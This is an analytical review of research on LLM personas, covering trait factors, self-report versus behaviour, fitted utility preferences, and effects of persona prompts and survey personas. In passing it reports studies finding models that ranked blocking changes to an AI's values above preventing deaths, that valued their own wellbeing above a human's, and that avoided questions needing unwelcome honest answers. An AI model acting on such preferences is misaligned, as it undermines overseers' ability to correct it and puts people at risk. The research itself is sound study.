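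For the language factors, the average ranged from 0.97 for talkative and responsible to 0.91 for absolutist. Absolutist fell to 0.61 when software engineering was left out, and no factor matched it when dialogue was left out. The researchers do not report a similar test that leaves out harnesses, which would have checked the adjustment more directly.

The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, with and without a release date in its name. These appear to be the same model, so the duplicate happens to provide a check on the scores' consistency. The two scores differ by a tolerable 0.3 to 0.7 on five of the factors. On the absolutist factor they are 2.38 and −0.66, so that factor is too unstable to infer much from it about an individual model.

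Planfulness was the only factor that correlated positively and significantly with task success, at 0.38, while the "responsible" factor correlated at −0.31. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but a correlation across models can't establish this. Newer models plan more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and are also more capable in many other ways, which could explain their success. The success figures are raw averages, so a model tested on easier benchmarks would look better.

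The traits are linked more strongly to a model's age than to its success. Newer models score lower on responsible (−0.68), energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). The researchers suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over the conversational style of older models, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Scores can also change a lot within a single family. On planful, GPT-5.1 scored −2.65, GPT-5.2 −1.62 and GPT-5.5 0.71, so one version's profile may be wrong for the next.

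### Comparing behaviour with self-reports

Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score, and with that many models, correlations between unrelated scores would average about 0.10. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests.

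The researchers had picked out pairs of traits they expected to correlate. "Planful" correlated with conscientiousness at 0.12, and "energetic" with extraversion at 0.07. "Responsible" correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, the opposite of the expected direction. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

They interpret this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. The result fits that interpretation, but the paired measures may simply be badly matched. Saying "we" and "please" while fixing software is a narrow form of agreeableness, as phrases like "Great, I can see" are of extraversion. The questionnaire scores also have problems, including a general tendency of models to claim or deny experiences, which affects their answers on many questionnaires. The Big Five may also be the wrong dimensions for models, as *Your LLM,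 Your Style* (2026) argues.

### A questionnaire written for language models

To address the problem of borrowed human traits, Juan Manuel Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things that language models in particular do, and reported the results in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and others cover needless refusals, hedging and apologies. Each of the 25 models answered 240 such statements and 60 multiple-choice scenarios 30 times each, in a new conversation every time.

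Contreras had planned to choose the number of factors mainly by parallel analysis, as Zhao and colleagues did. But parallel analysis gave 19 factors, most of them small and apparently artifacts of the method. Contreras therefore compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, which kept the most statements (100), replicated best and were easy to interpret. The choice of five is partly a judgement, because the comparison did not include solutions with fewer factors. Contreras also used a different rotation from Zhao and colleagues, oblimin, which lets factors correlate. Deference and verbosity correlated at 0.38.

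Contreras tested the factors against behaviour by giving the models 20 ordinary requests and collecting 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of those responses for the same five traits.

| Factor | How high scorers describe themselves | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user and engaging with them | 0.18 |
| Deference | Staying within the request and withholding judgement | −0.10 |
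| Guardedness | Cautious, and ready to refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
| Boldness | Original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.40 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, because a panel of three language models rated all the responses and agreed with the people at 0.51 on average, and at 0.63 for guardedness. People and the panel evidently both identified which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions did not match. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

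Verbosity may be an exception, but with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity had little connection with how many words a model wrote (0.12). It may instead reflect whether a model adds things nobody asked for, which is closer to what the statements describe.

Models' answers to the statements and to the scenarios about the same behaviours were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 on average), even though both are self-reports. Contreras suggests that rating statements may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. If so, the questionnaire could measure that persona accurately but not how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

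The failure is informative because the factors did very well on internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the factors from one half of the runs matched those from the other half with a congruence of at least 0.957. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match shows that the models answer consistently, not that a new set of models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity dropped to 0.611.

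### Factors within a single model

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) mostly trained small add-ons that strengthen or weaken the Big Five traits, but they also looked for factors that nobody had specified in advance in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each, in which a simulated user had one of 25 characters and followed one of 100 scenarios. They then added 72 two-choice questions, one at a time, to the end of each conversation and ran a factor analysis on the answers.

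The analysis found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to teach) and epistemic caution (roughly, being careful about claiming to know things). Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.87. The factors only partly replicated with other models.

Unlike the other two studies, Baines and colleagues also tried to change a factor. They trained one add-on to raise initiative and another to lower it. The first worked, but the second had a weaker and less specific effect, and both reduced epistemic caution. This is some evidence that initiative is more than a pattern in the questionnaire answers, but also that it isn't independent of the other factors.

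The method is "unsupervised" in the sense that nobody specified the traits in advance. But the 72 questions limit which traits it can find, and the answers are closer to self-report than to a record of behaviour. A model's answers after 15 turns also depend on those turns. For example, an angry user may change the tone of the conversation and therefore the model's answers.

### Whether the three sets of factors agree

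Judging by their names, a few traits may match across the three sets. Tone could be related to the social wording in "responsible" and "energetic", and to Contreras's responsiveness. Epistemic caution sounds like the opposite of boldness, and initiative like the opposite of deference. Talkative and verbosity measure different things, although their names look like the closest match. Talkative concerns sentence form, while verbosity concerns unrequested additions. Planful has no obvious counterpart in either of the other sets.

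We should not expect close agreement, because a factor analysis can only summarise its data. None of the ten action groups in A-B-D is refusal, so guardedness could hardly have appeared there. Contreras's questionnaire was not about agents' work with tools.

A-B-D and Contreras's questionnaire describe how models differ from one another, while Baines and colleagues' analysis of Llama describes how one model varies between conversations. If every model always wrote responses of its own fixed length, length would be an important factor across models but not within any of them. Tone could instead vary widely with the user in every model while all the models had the same average, which would make it a factor only within models. A full description of a persona would need both kinds of factor, because how a persona responds to different situations is part of what distinguishes it.

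Scoring the same models on more than one set of traits would be a better test than comparing trait names. About ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, appear in both A-B-D and Contreras's study. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so only a strong correlation would be detectable. Giving Contreras's published 100-item questionnaire to the remaining A-B-D models would make the comparison much more sensitive without requiring new trajectories.

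## Preferences fitted to a model's choices

Preferences can reveal what models have in common, because a researcher can estimate them from one model's choices alone. Factors that come from comparing models reveal little about this. If a model chooses many times between pairs of options, the researcher can estimate a number for each option, called its utility. The utilities put the options in order, and the difference between two options' utilities predicts how often the model will choose one over the other.

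Most recent work of this kind builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of events, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They gave a model two events at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open and 5 commercial models, usually sending each prompt ten times at temperature 1. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences.

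### From choices to utilities

Utilities have to allow for the randomness of sampled answers, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an option's utility on any one occasion as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

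Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 2, a kayak 1 and ten dollars 0, each with a variance of 1. The horse and the kayak differ by 1, and the standard deviation of that difference is √2, or about 1.41. Since Φ(1/1.41) is 0.76, the model should choose the horse about 76% of the time. It should also choose the kayak over the ten dollars 76% of the time. The horse and the money differ by 2, so it should choose the horse over the money 92% of the time. A researcher who had seen only the first two comparisons could predict the third and then check it. If each variance were 4, the same utilities would predict weaker preferences, and the model would choose the horse over the kayak only 64% of the time.

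To fit the model, a computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would not change them.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They fitted a first set of utilities to a random selection of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose options had appeared in few comparisons. Asking about outcomes with very different utilities would have taught them very little.

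They also presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour a particular letter. If a model always answers "A", testing only one order makes the model appear to strongly prefer whichever option came first. Pooling both orders gives each option 50% of the choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt has no option for it. Their evidence is that utilities fitted to the pooled answers predict other choices better. But pooling would also improve the predictions if the habit were hiding a weak preference, so this result fits both explanations.

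### What coherence means here

Mazeika and colleagues mainly claim that large models have coherent preferences and that coherence increases with scale. They tested this in two main ways.

One test looks for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. No set of utilities can represent a cycle. If a model chose at random, cycles would occur 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results of the three comparisons are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

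The other test is held-out accuracy, which is how often the option with the higher utility wins in comparisons that weren't used to fit the utilities. This accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It is also evidence against an objection from philosophers that a utility function is easy to fit to almost any choices. A thousand fitted numbers (500 means and 500 variances) could not predict unseen choices among 124,750 pairs unless the choices had some structure.

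However, the structure could be quite crude. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, always preferred the better group, and settled every pair within a group by a coin toss. Three outcomes could form a cycle only if they all came from the same group, which happens about 4% of the time, and even then they would form one only a quarter of the time. This model would have a cycle rate of about 1% and a held-out accuracy of about 90%, even though it had no real preference between most outcomes of similar value. Real models probably have finer preferences than this, but both tests are much better at detecting a broad ranking than at checking its details.

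The researchers also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, which fits other evidence that models share much of their default persona. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, rewordings and typing errors. They also changed little when the question followed a long software-engineering task. None of these variations changed what the model was choosing between or gave it a reason to answer differently.

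### How a small preference becomes a large exchange rate

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to each:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Utilities fitted to a model's choices show how many units of one thing have the same utility as one unit of another. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

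These figures may make the model's choices sound more extreme than they were. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. With a difference of 0.46 and a slope of 0.2, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But with a noise variance of 1 on each option, the model would choose the preferred country only 63% of the time when the number of lives was equal. If the slope were 1, the same preference would give an exchange rate of only 1.6 to one. A shallow curve means that the model hardly responds to the number of lives, which is troubling in itself but is a different problem from a strong bias between countries.

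### Reading preferences from token scores

Repeated sampling is unnecessary if researchers can see the scores that a model gives to the tokens "A" and "B". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), two economists point out that the softmax is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the person picks the highest total. The token scores play the part of the utilities and the temperature sets the amount of noise:

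log odds of A over B = (u_A − u_B) / τ

A difference of 1 at τ = 1 gives a probability of 73%, close to the 76% in the Thurstonian example. The noise follows a slightly different curve.

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios. A typical prompt offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They read the scores directly for seven open models and estimated the preferences of five commercial ones mainly from repeated answers. All the models had to answer without reasoning first.

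To remove position bias, the researchers swapped the portfolios and took half the difference between the two score gaps. Suppose the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by 3 in the original order and by 1 after the swap. The model will probably answer "A" both times, and certainly will at temperature 0. Half the difference is 1, so the model prefers the portfolio that came first in the original order, and the remaining 2 points are position bias. A model that always answers "A" can therefore still have a preference, which pooling answers at temperature 0 would have missed in this case.

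The researchers then tested whether the choices obeyed six rules that economists expect of stable preferences. A score of 1 means full compliance.

| Rule | What it requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the options | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk wins | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another, the preference passes through indifference | 1.000 for every model |
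| Transitivity | Preferences do not form cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

A reflexivity score of 0.001, such as Qwen 3 14B's, means the model chose the same letter 99.95% of the time when the portfolios were identical. For the last rule, a score of 0.5 in a single comparison means the odds changed by a factor of three. A model that preferred one portfolio by 80% to 20% might then prefer it by 92% to 8%, or only 57% to 43%, because of a third portfolio that nobody should want.

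The rules about the order of preferences therefore hold well, but those about their strength do not. This means the results are more reliable for finding which option a model prefers than for calculating exchange rates, which depend on strength. The high scores also describe preferences after the correction for position. Asking a model once gives an uncorrected answer, which may depend on which option is listed first if the model prefers the two about equally.

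Every model was averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much by fitting the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

in which μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Compare a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation with one that has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. The riskier one has the higher value if β is below about 0.0057. The estimate for Qwen 3 8B was 0.003, so it should tend to choose the risky portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, should tend to choose the safe one. Both count as risk-averse, but they would give an investor different advice. This caution may also be specific to investments, since most models recommended the impulsive action more often than not in the everyday dilemmas that divided people.

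The same study includes something close to a planted-persona test for utilities. The researchers finetuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045, then estimated β from choices the model had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close enough for practical purposes, although the paper's standard errors do not support its statement that the targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The method can evidently recover a known preference, but recovering an ordinary default preference is harder, because here the training acted directly on the token scores the method uses and made the model far more consistent.

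### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choices between imaginary events, or portfolios that nobody will buy, have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. They fitted the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the softmax formula, and added a term for position bias. They report utilities on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

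In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors or joke meanings for acronyms). When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, most models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models, although this trend was not statistically significant among models that did not reason before answering.

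Wang and colleagues reasonably describe this behaviour as an aversion to tedium. But all three tedious tasks have checkable answers, unlike the creative ones. A model that was only avoiding mistakes would also choose the shorter list of conversions.

The second experiment used 200 questions in the style of the website Quora. Models tended to prefer explaining concepts and troubleshooting to recommending products or making ethical judgements. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 points. At a gap of 600, the model chooses the preferred type 97% of the time. In a wider analysis of 514 questions, models avoided those where they judged that an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equally preferred one only 14% of the time.

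The most popular category consisted of 20 "leisure" questions. The researchers had let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model write questions that would lead to similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these to questions that people had asked. Models may like returning to subjects they choose for themselves, but they may also have been responding partly to the style, since only the leisure questions were written by a language model. Comparing the leisure questions with model-written questions on ordinary subjects would separate these explanations.

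In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models agreed less about industries than they had about types of question, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

Wang and colleagues also tested the claim about coherence and scale on these new choices. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). This supports *Utility Engineering*, but position bias explains part of it. They counted cycles in the raw choices and randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option and saw each pair once would have cycles in a quarter of its triples, the same share as if it had chosen at random. Some models came close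 to always picking the first option. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it by 964 points, or odds of 257 to one.

Without the most biased models, the correlation for the questions was still −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is compatible with no trend. The researchers argue that the unfiltered result matters more, because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever the cause. This is right for predicting raw behaviour, but for inferring a persona it matters whether a larger model has more consistent preferences or is merely less affected by the order of the options.

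### Making one option better

A more demanding test is to improve an option slightly and see whether the model responds. If it prefers A to B, and an improved version A⁺ to A, it should also prefer A⁺ to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle. Random triples rarely test this because they seldom include two versions of the same outcome.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. A ladder about receiving a generator, for example, might run from a barely working one to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and the researchers kept only the ladders whose order GPT-5.5 agreed with. They then compared each version with each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times. A ladder passed against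 a given statement if the win rate never fell from one version to the next better one.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these seven-point curves passed, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. They could recognise an improvement, but this did not always carry over when they compared the outcome with something else.

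Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. Defenders of stable utilities could reply that the test is very strict, since one small dip fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at only about 8% of steps. The researchers' other measures also show strong order. On average, a rising curve explained 93% of the variation in win rates, and a version's place on its ladder helped predict held-out choices.

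Random noise is a weaker defence because the researchers used temperature 0, so many dips probably reflect a consistent reaction to particular wording. In Thurstonian terms, each sentence has its own small error that more sampling won't remove. Utilities with such errors can still be useful, but a small difference between two sentences' utilities is poor evidence of a difference in what the model values.

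The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. This is sometimes reasonable, since even the worst generator is better than a war. But a model that always answered "A" would also pass every time, with a win rate of exactly 50% at every step. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Ranking models by their pass rates is therefore risky.

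With that caution, the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning are as follows:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues emphasise that reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model and that the full-sized model did worse than Mini. Reasoning helped two of the other models only slightly, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. As for scale, three recent models from one company can't overturn a trend across 23 models of very different abilities, but they do show that a larger model is not always more coherent.

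The researchers also found the lowest pass rates for religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. The evidence for this is limited, because the study had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

### The same choice in a different task

Most real requests come with a purpose, such as writing an essay or a social media post. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) refitted utilities for five models in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral prompt with no task. They used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself. They compared every pair of outcomes 20 times per context, and each model could reason in writing within the context before it chose.

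The overall rankings correlated at 0.96 between contexts. This is the study's best evidence for stable utilities, but it is less conclusive than it looks. If we split 50 ranked outcomes into five consecutive groups of ten and randomly shuffled the order within each group, the old and new rankings would still correlate at about 0.96.

The order of outcomes also mostly stayed the same within a single domain, with average correlations between contexts ranging from 0.88 for human lives to 0.96 for AI agency and world events. But for human lives, the correlation between the two contexts that differed most averaged 0.71, and for one model it was 0.42. Overall, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the five contexts. The average change was 2.5 places out of 50.

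Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most sensitive to context, because 33% of its comparisons between contexts were significant, against 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the average outcome moved by about the same amount in both models' rankings, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. More of Claude's comparisons were significant apparently because its preferences were measured more precisely, rather than because they were less stable. Even so, in the school essay context, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for none of the regions in the neutral, news and Reddit contexts.

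Exchange rates varied more across contexts than rankings did. To calculate them, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. The largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and about 1.89 times for human lives against money. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates exaggerates the spread somewhat, and ratios become erratic when the denominator is close to zero.

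In another respect, the figure may understate the problem. The researchers say that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, but this is true only if a model's utility rises in proportion to the amount of money. *Utility Engineering* found that utilities usually follow the logarithm of the quantity. On a logarithmic curve where one dollar has a utility of zero, a life worth a million dollars in one context would be worth about 220 billion in a context where the ratio was 1.89 times as high. Both numbers are too sensitive to the shape of the curve to be taken literally or to describe a model's values well.

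The effect of context is harder to dismiss as noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models rank 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

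A defender of stable utilities can best reply that the contexts changed what the model was being asked. A script for someone else's video blog should express views that suit the speaker, so the model may have been predicting what that person would prefer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it thinks the user wants. The neutral prompt does not settle which ranking is the model's own, because it is also a context, and few people use a model in that context.

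A model with a stable persona could still have different utilities in different contexts, if they vary with the task in a consistent way. Researchers could test this by estimating how each kind of context shifts the utilities, then predicting the model's choices in a context they had left out of the fit. If the predictions failed, the researchers would have a separate list of preferences for each context and little reason to attribute them all to one persona.

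## What persona prompts change in a model's responses

Researchers write persona prompts to change a model's answers, whereas a request for a news article or a school essay changes them only as a side effect. Comparing answers with and without a persona prompt shows how far the model can move from its default persona. The comparison needs controls because answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the role.

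Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor in 60% of medical conversations when it has no persona prompt, and in 70% when the prompt begins "You are a nurse". Any extra sentence might have had this effect, so the researcher should also try a neutral role in many wordings, such as "a helpful assistant" and "a supportive aide". If those wordings produce rates from 52% to 71%, the nurse prompt's 70% is within the range that changes in wording can produce. If the rates all stay between 58% and 62%, the role probably matters. The researcher should also test the prompt on held-out questions, because a prompt adjusted until it works on forty questions may work on only those forty.

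Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven models with no persona prompt, with 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant" and with 162 personas, including a dentist and Fidel Castro. The neutral wordings mostly gave results close to those without a prompt, while results varied much more across the personas. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was 38.56 percentage points more accurate as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Testing 162 prompts instead of 30 tends to widen the gap between the best and worst scores, but only by about 30% if the scores followed a bell curve.

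The neutral wordings also changed answers to questionnaires about attitudes such as altruism and traditionalism. They produced statistically significant differences in 35 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the personas. A significant difference between two prompts is therefore weak evidence that the persona caused it.

Some habits persisted with every persona. On a test about social stereotypes, "unknown" was the right answer to half of the questions. GPT-4 chose "unknown" too often with all 162 personas, while two smaller models, Zephyr and Gemma-2B, chose it too rarely with all of them. GPT-4's habit looks like caution in its default persona. The smaller models' habit could equally be poor reading comprehension, which a persona prompt would not fix.

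### How far a prompt can move a trait

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* measures movement away from the default in both directions. The researchers put some of the benchmark's statements in the system prompt as principles, for example "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", then ask the model whether it would say others about the same trait. If the shift is consistent, their steerability index reduces to

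steerability upwards = (p₊ − p₀) / R

steerability downwards = (p₀ − p₋) / R

where p₀ is the model's average score on the trait by default, p₊ and p₋ are its averages after steering up and down, and R is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* reports results for six models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.22 when steered upwards and 0.56 when steered downwards, while IBM's Granite-7B averaged 0.05 and 0.16. The models were generally easier to steer down than up.

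Part of this asymmetry could arise because a score near the limit of the scale has little room to move in that direction. Suppose R is 1 and a model scores 0.9 for agreeableness by default. If one prompt raises the score to 0.95 and another lowers it to 0.5, the indices are 0.05 and 0.40, and the model looks eight times as easy to make less agreeable as to make more agreeable. But the score had only 0.1 of room to rise and 0.9 to fall, so the upward prompt used 50% of the available room and the downward one 44%. Dividing each shift by the available room would distinguish a default near the limit of the scale from one that resists change.

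Another problem is that persona prompts can change whether a model responds as an AI or as someone with a personal life. In the researchers' free-text examples, Llama-3-8B was asked whether it often starts arguments. By default, it responded that, as a digital assistant, it has no personal interactions. Given one kind principle, it responded that it tries to avoid conflict, and given one unkind principle, that it loves to stir the pot. Both principles had this effect, which is not a change in agreeableness. Comparing two opposite roles removes the shared effect, but it remains when either role is compared with no persona prompt.

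### Predicting the effect of a persona

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared prompts that differ in just one attribute. A model chooses between answers A and B, and the effect of the attribute is the change in its log odds:

effect = log odds of A with one value − log odds of A with another value

If a model chooses A with probability 0.8 when the prompt describes someone comfortable with risk, and 0.5 when it describes someone who avoids risk, the effect is the difference in log-odds, 1.39 − 0 = 1.39.

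The researchers measured 57 attributes, including age, occupation, sleep quality and core values, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version of it. They wanted to know whether post-training changes persona effects in a regular way, which they described with a multiplier called a gain:

effect after training = gain × effect before training

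The simplest account uses one gain for all attributes and question types. A more detailed one uses a separate gain for each attribute on each of three types of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements), for 171 gains in all. Zhou and colleagues fitted both accounts to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

Training changed the effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, finetuning on example responses strengthened the effects of 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. The separate gains predicted results on the new questions better than the single gain did in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was statistically significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the separate gains reduced the typical error only from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, and most of what either account could predict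 came from the single gain.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a pattern of gains learned in one setting helps in another:

| What changed | Whether the old pattern helped |
|---|---|
| The model | Rarely. With one adjustment for overall strength, it did worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 transfers. With two adjustments, it made almost no difference. |
| The wording of the prompt | Usually not. Fitting new gains beat rescaling the old ones in all six pairs tested. |
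| Only the worked examples before the question | Yes, in four of six pairs |
| The country named in the prompt | Yes, in all five models tested |

A researcher with one finished model and no base version has a simpler question to answer: do effects measured with one prompt still hold after the prompt is reworded? In Qwen3, the effects measured with the original prompt accounted for only 28% of the squared size of those measured with the reworded one. Multiplying all the original effects by a single number raised this to 81%, so rewording had mostly changed how strongly the model responded. In OLMo-3, the figure was 70% with or without a multiplier and 75% with newly fitted gains, so rewording had changed the pattern of effects.

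High correlations can hide such changes. Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 in one setting and 0.9 and 1.1 in another. The order reverses, yet the two patterns correlate at 0.98 if we don't first subtract each pattern's average. In the study, subtracting the averages reduced the correlations between wordings from 0.97–0.99 to 0.15–0.63.

An attribute also has less effect in a long profile than in a short prompt. When the researchers added one trait to a long profile, or replaced one detail in it, the effect in base models was only 2–10% of its size in a short prompt. This could be because other details compete with it or because the prompt is longer. The effect of a trait such as "cautious" on its own is therefore a poor guide to its effect within a full character description.

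Zhou and colleagues tested only forced choices between two answers, which leaves open how well these patterns hold when a model writes freely.

### Survey answers with and without a persona

Surveys let researchers check a model's answers against those of the people it is imitating. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used 31 questions and 2,596 American respondents from the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered each question once with a description of the respondent's age, education, religion and up to five other attributes, and once with the same prompt but no description.

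The descriptions made almost no difference overall. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without them and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.1% of the time without them and 39.8% with them. Guessing would give 27.3%. The descriptions had a much larger effect on a few questions, such as one about confidence in the United Nations. The paper's table of subgroups marks only a few differences as significant, and some of those are improvements, although the abstract says that personas significantly worsen performance in many cases.

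Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, got a more favourable result. They tested six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four American and German surveys. From each survey they took ten questions on which people mostly agreed and ten on which they were most divided. They described each respondent to the model with five attributes, then compared the distribution of the model's answers with that of the human answers. For the baseline, they asked the model each question without a persona, once for every respondent.

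On average, personas brought the distribution of the model's answers closer to the human one with every method of choosing the attributes. They worked better on divisive questions than on others, while models without personas did better where people agreed. This makes sense if a model without a persona gives roughly the majority's answer, because it needs some information about the respondent to depart from that answer on a question that splits people.

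The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of individuals but gets the distribution badly wrong. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them gets the distribution exactly right but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. A persona prompt can therefore improve the distribution while making individual predictions worse. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) similarly reports that personas matched distributions clearly better than a baseline without them but had only limited success in matching individuals.

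The prompts also contained different information. Taday Morocho and colleagues used only demographic attributes, while Fröhling and colleagues could choose from hundreds of survey answers. Their best methods picked answers statistically related to the target question, and five of those answers predict someone's opinion far better than age and income do.

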